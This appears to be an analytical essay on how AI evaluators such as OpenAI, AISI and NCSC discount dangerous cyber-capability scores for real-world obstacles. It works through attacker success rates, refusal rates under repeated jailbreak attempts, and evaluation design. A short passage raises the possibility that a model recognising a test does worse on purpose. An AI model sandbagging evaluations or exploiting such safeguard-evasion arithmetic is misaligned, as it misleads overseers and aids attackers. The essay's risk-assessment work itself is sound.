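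The developer can repair the argument by adding the missing obstacles to a test and showing that the model still fails. AISI's move from The Last Ones to Zero Energy produced different results for different models. In April, an assessor could have argued that Mythos Preview's success did not extend to hardened networks. GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy would have given some support to the same argument about that model. The two Astra models then solved the range in every completed run, so the argument would not have that support in their case.

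A developer can also cite friction while conceding that the model can do the harmful task. The argument is then that the remaining risk is acceptable because defenders would stop most attempts. More test results from undefended networks cannot support this argument, because they don't show how often defenders would stop an attack.

Errors in the two kinds of argument multiply. A tester who trusted the 5% figure for GPT-4 Turbo and then divided it by ten for field friction would have estimated a success rate of 0.5%. With the better software and the same discount, the estimate would have been 7.1%, or 14 times as high. Discounting a score from a weak test counts some of the model's apparent unreliability twice, because the testers' own limitations have already lowered the score.

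### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI rates models under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards a model needs. In cybersecurity, a "High" model removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks. It could do so by automating either complete operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks. The definition includes some of the difficulty of real attacks, so a test without defences cannot fully settle whether a model meets it.

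OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, very capable in cybersecurity but below the level it calls High, because the model did not operate consistently enough. OpenAI explained this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the next version on 5 February. The company had studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently.

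In this case, poor reliability did lower a rating. OpenAI reasoned that consistency lets an attacker cause damage on a larger scale or avoid discovery. This fits the earlier calculation that an unreliable agent gains little from retries when each attempt is likely to get it caught. But OpenAI measured the inconsistency in tests and did not estimate how much worse the model would do in the field. Its reasoning also applies better to an attacker who must stay hidden than to one who can fail with little consequence on a private copy.

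The rating lasted only one version. OpenAI measures consistency by how often a model succeeds on a single attempt at CVE-Bench, a set of vulnerable web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much. OpenAI also used other tests and evidence, so those three runs may not have decided the rating. Still, an assessor who treats inconsistency as a protection needs enough runs to tell a real weakness from chance.

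For its security puzzles, OpenAI instead records whether a model succeeds within 12 attempts. This is a suitable measure for an attacker who can keep trying and recognise success, but the single-attempt score is more relevant if the attacker must avoid being noticed. The two Codex models did about equally well on the puzzles, so OpenAI concluded that peak ability had not materially changed.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks. OpenAI listed the ways the tests were too easy. Its cyber range had no defences or monitoring that could interrupt an attack, and the best route was easier to find because the range lacked the clutter of a network that people have used for years. OpenAI concluded that excelling on all three benchmarks was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

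OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule the capability out. The assessment therefore recorded friction in the field as an uncertainty, which OpenAI resolved in favour of more safeguards. This was a sensible way to use an easy test, since failing it would have been good evidence for a lower rating but passing it did not settle whether the model had the capability.

OpenAI took a similar approach in biology, where it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. The four biology tests in the system card consist of written questions about laboratory work, such as how to fix a faulty procedure, and nobody has to carry out the answers. All the models compared in the card scored below the median expert on one set of questions and above on another. OpenAI did not lower the rating to account for the difficulty a novice would have doing the work by hand. It also counts refusals as successes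 when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that it does not mistake a refusal for inability.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's next level, "Critical", requires much more. A model must be able either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out a complete new attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

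OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and tests run over the previous few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the finding preliminary and had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI again acted before further tests could resolve the uncertainty, pausing any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

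OpenAI settled the question on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in some browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws while doing so. When experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it broke out of the browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

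This published reasoning leaves out active defenders. That is reasonable for finding software flaws, because an attacker can search a private copy that nobody is watching. A defender may still catch the attacker using the finished exploit, but by then the attacker has done the work the rating is based on.

OpenAI's evidence that Astra can carry out a complete attack on a defended organisation is weaker, though the framework requires only one of the two conditions. A browser and an operating system also may not amount to "many" critical systems. Irregular, which tested Astra independently, did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. By Barnett and Thiergart's logic, OpenAI's successes outweigh those failures as evidence of whether Astra can do such work at all. Irregular's results are better evidence that some targets are beyond it.

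Later tests gave the rating some support. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report from CursDeGuvernare, describes the agents' experiments and self-made tools on Zero Energy as consistent with the Critical level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by November OpenAI had also rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

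thezvi doubts that the new models deserve Critical in biology but is not confident. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and its scores on some biology tests fell slightly. A model that recognises a test might do worse on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart warn of the same problem, which would make any discount unsafe, because the assessor would be lowering a score that was already too low.

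### Safeguards did the work of a discount

OpenAI released Astra despite the model's Critical rating. The company argued that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It based its lower estimate of the remaining risk on protections it controls, and did not claim that the model would often fail in the field.

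Relying on safeguards is easier to defend, because OpenAI can test its own safeguards and tighten them later. But repeated attempts can also get past safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer.

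OpenAI adds monitoring that can flag such users. If each refusal carried a 10% chance of a permanent ban, the chance of ever getting an answer would be about 48%, even for someone who never stopped trying. A user who can open new accounts would do better. These figures overstate what an attacker gains, because one answer would rarely be enough for a whole attack. They still show that an assessor should examine a 91.5% refusal rate as critically as a low success rate.

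### British testers and the advice to organisations

AISI does not rate models or decide on their release. In its April report on Mythos Preview, it said it was uncertain how the results would apply to well-defended systems. In a July comparison, it repeated that its test ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both times, AISI limited its claims but did not change the scores. Despite this uncertainty, it told organisations in April to improve their basic security straight away.

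In December, AISI was more specific about how a real attack differs from a test. In a statement that Mathur quotes, it said an attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards, find a way into the network, and avoid or outrun any security team. AISI did not quantify these obstacles. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, according to Help Net Security, so the results do not directly measure marginal risk.

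Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, told organisations that might be attacked that the same results did not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today", as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

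Both statements can be true because the first is about hardened organisations and the second is about typical ones. Lowering the estimated danger by the same amount for both groups would mislead both.

Haigh advised organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, take systems they can't monitor off the internet, and watch continuously for intruders. An assessor should not count these recommended measures as friction that already exists, particularly when many organisations are slow to install updates.

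The table summarises how friction affected each decision.

| Assessor and subject | How the assessor treated friction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex | Inconsistency in tests lowered the rating | Below High in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Missing defences left as stated uncertainty | Treated as High |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex in biology | Difficulty of manual work had no stated effect | Treated as High |
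| OpenAI, Astra, August | Uncertainty left open while testing continued | "Cannot rule out" Critical; some work paused |
| OpenAI, Astra, September | Hardened software tested; active defenders not considered | Critical |
| AISI, Mythos Preview, April | Missing defences left as stated uncertainty | No rating; advice to improve basic security |
| AISI, Astra models, December | Some friction tested, the rest listed as barriers | No rating; harder tests planned |
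| NCSC, advice to organisations, December | Left as uncertainty for hardened networks, but not assumed for typical ones | Advice to review old risk assessments |

### The case for counting friction

If assessors ignored practical obstacles, they would rate some harmless abilities as dangerous. CSIS points out that a model may be able to explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply the centrifuges or the uranium. A test of the explanation would give almost no evidence of whether an ordinary person could build a bomb.

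CSIS proposes measuring marginal risk, an approach it compares to guidance on misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American standards agency. It wants testers to report the actor, the obstacle, the remaining limits and the specific harm. They would also report the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise, and whether the same ability helps defenders. Because reliability is included, this approach would measure an unreliable agent's effect for each kind of actor instead of applying the same reduction in estimated risk to everyone.

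In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for producing a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI. Yet the randomised laboratory trial found that AI had no significant effect on completing the work. An assessor who used the written result to estimate what novices can make would probably overstate the danger. For a laboratory with trained staff, the written result might be more relevant than the trial.

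The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that safety depends on the setting in which someone uses a model, so a test of the model alone cannot establish it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's risk framework rests on a similar point. These are good arguments against treating a test score as an estimate of harm, but an assessor can't tell from them whether to adjust the estimate up or down. Some field settings are easier than many tests, such as when an expert operator has a leaked network map and the target company hasn't installed its updates.

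An assessor who counts on materials being hard to obtain is partly counting on policies that have to be maintained. In 2023, for example, the US health department issued a framework for checking orders of synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from turning dangerous digital designs into physical material. CSIS reports that an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later.

### What a wrong discount costs

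Too much caution also does harm. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to hacking. Defenders waiting for access to a model can't use it to find flaws in their own systems. A justified discount for unreliability in the field would avoid some of this harm.

Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, H the cost of the harm that follows if a discount is wrong, and w the chance that it is wrong. Applying the discount has an expected cost of wH. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − w)C. The assessor should apply it only if

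w < C / (C + H)

If the harm would be 20 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards, an assessor has to be more than 95% sure that the discount is right to accept it. If the two were equally bad, the assessor would only have to think the discount more likely right than wrong. An assessor who considers the harm mild can therefore reasonably accept a discount that another rejects, even if they agree on all the evidence.

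A discount can also become wrong over time. Suppose the same 20-to-1 ratio applies and the discount is certainly right on the day of release, but each month brings a 2% chance that attackers find a better tool or method that defeats it. The chance that it has failed is about 4% after two months and 6% after three. The limit is 4.8%, so the assessor would have to check the discount again before the end of the third month.

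Recent experience suggests that assessments can go out of date quickly enough to cause practical problems. OpenAI issued its first High rating for cybersecurity, a precautionary one, and its first Critical rating about seven months later. AISI raised its forecasts of cyber progress throughout 2026, and according to CursDeGuvernare the models still exceeded them. Engadget reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Haigh tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

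If a developer has discounted a risk too much, it can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. AISI found in July that recent open models matched the cyber ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Haigh, citing a lag of 4 to 6 months, expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI cautioned that its figures do not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps in ability. If they do so with a similar lag, a discount that depends on OpenAI's control of access to Astra will be justified for only months.

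### One score and two attackers

GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Irregular's complete attack scenarios was 59%. An assessor who believes that difficulties in the field cut this rate tenfold would use 5.9%. Whether that reduction is justified depends on the attacker. The calculations below treat the score as the chance that one attempt succeeds and use times and prices from a different test, Zero Energy. They are therefore useful for comparing ways of reasoning, not for forecasting attacks.

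A persistent criminal who wants ransoms will accept any victim. At $429 per attempt, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, $100,000 pays for 233 attempts. These would produce about 137 victims without friction and 14 with it, so with friction the same money buys about a tenth as much harm. But the criminal still gets 14 victims, and would get 35 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168, even if the success rate stayed the same.

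The criminal could remove the rest of the discount by choosing targets. An average of 5.9% could mean that every target is difficult, or that the agent succeeds 59% of the time against one target in ten and never against the others. In the second case, a criminal who can easily recognise the weak targets would direct all 233 attempts at them, and the total would return to 137 successes.

To keep the tenfold discount, the assessor would need success rates from a sample of the organisations that criminals really attack, including badly defended ones. Even if the average rate were low, the assessor would also need evidence that agents can't identify the weak organisations in advance, and that each attempt costs enough to limit the number of attempts. The firewall and Unit 42 cases are evidence against the idea that attackers give up after meeting a strong defence.

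Police action could make the discount larger. If each failed attempt had a 1% chance of ending the campaign through an arrest or seizure of equipment, the criminal could expect about 89 victims without friction and 6 with it, a fifteenfold difference. The assessor would need records of how often failed attacks end campaigns this way.

This attacker has a single chance to shut down one particular power station. Staff watch its network day and night, and once they find an intruder they will disconnect the affected systems and close the way in. The attacker succeeds only if the agent can defeat the site and finishes before anyone removes it. Each figure in the table is the 59% score multiplied by the chance of finishing in time, based on the median times from Zero Energy and the assumption that the models differ only in speed.

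| Chance of removal each hour | Success at GPT-6 Astra's pace | Success at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 51% |
| 5% | 7% | 27% |
| 20% | under 0.01% | 2% |

With a 5% chance of removal each hour, the assessor's tenfold discount is about right for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the same security team cuts the chance of success by only a little more than half, so an assessor who kept the tenfold discount would underestimate the danger about fourfold.

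The 59% is also an average over many scenarios, so the true figure for one power station could be very different. Irregular's failures against fully hardened targets suggest it would be lower, but an attacker could raise it by obtaining a map of the network or practising on a copy of the station's software.

The evidence for this discount would have to come from the site or from others like it. Testers would run unannounced exercises in which an agent tries to stay hidden, and time how long staff take to remove it. They would also have to show that the attacker has only one chance and can't return through a supplier's connection or rehearse the whole attack elsewhere. They would need to repeat the exercises for each faster model. Even then, the assessor might not accept the result, because a 7% chance of losing a power station may be too high.
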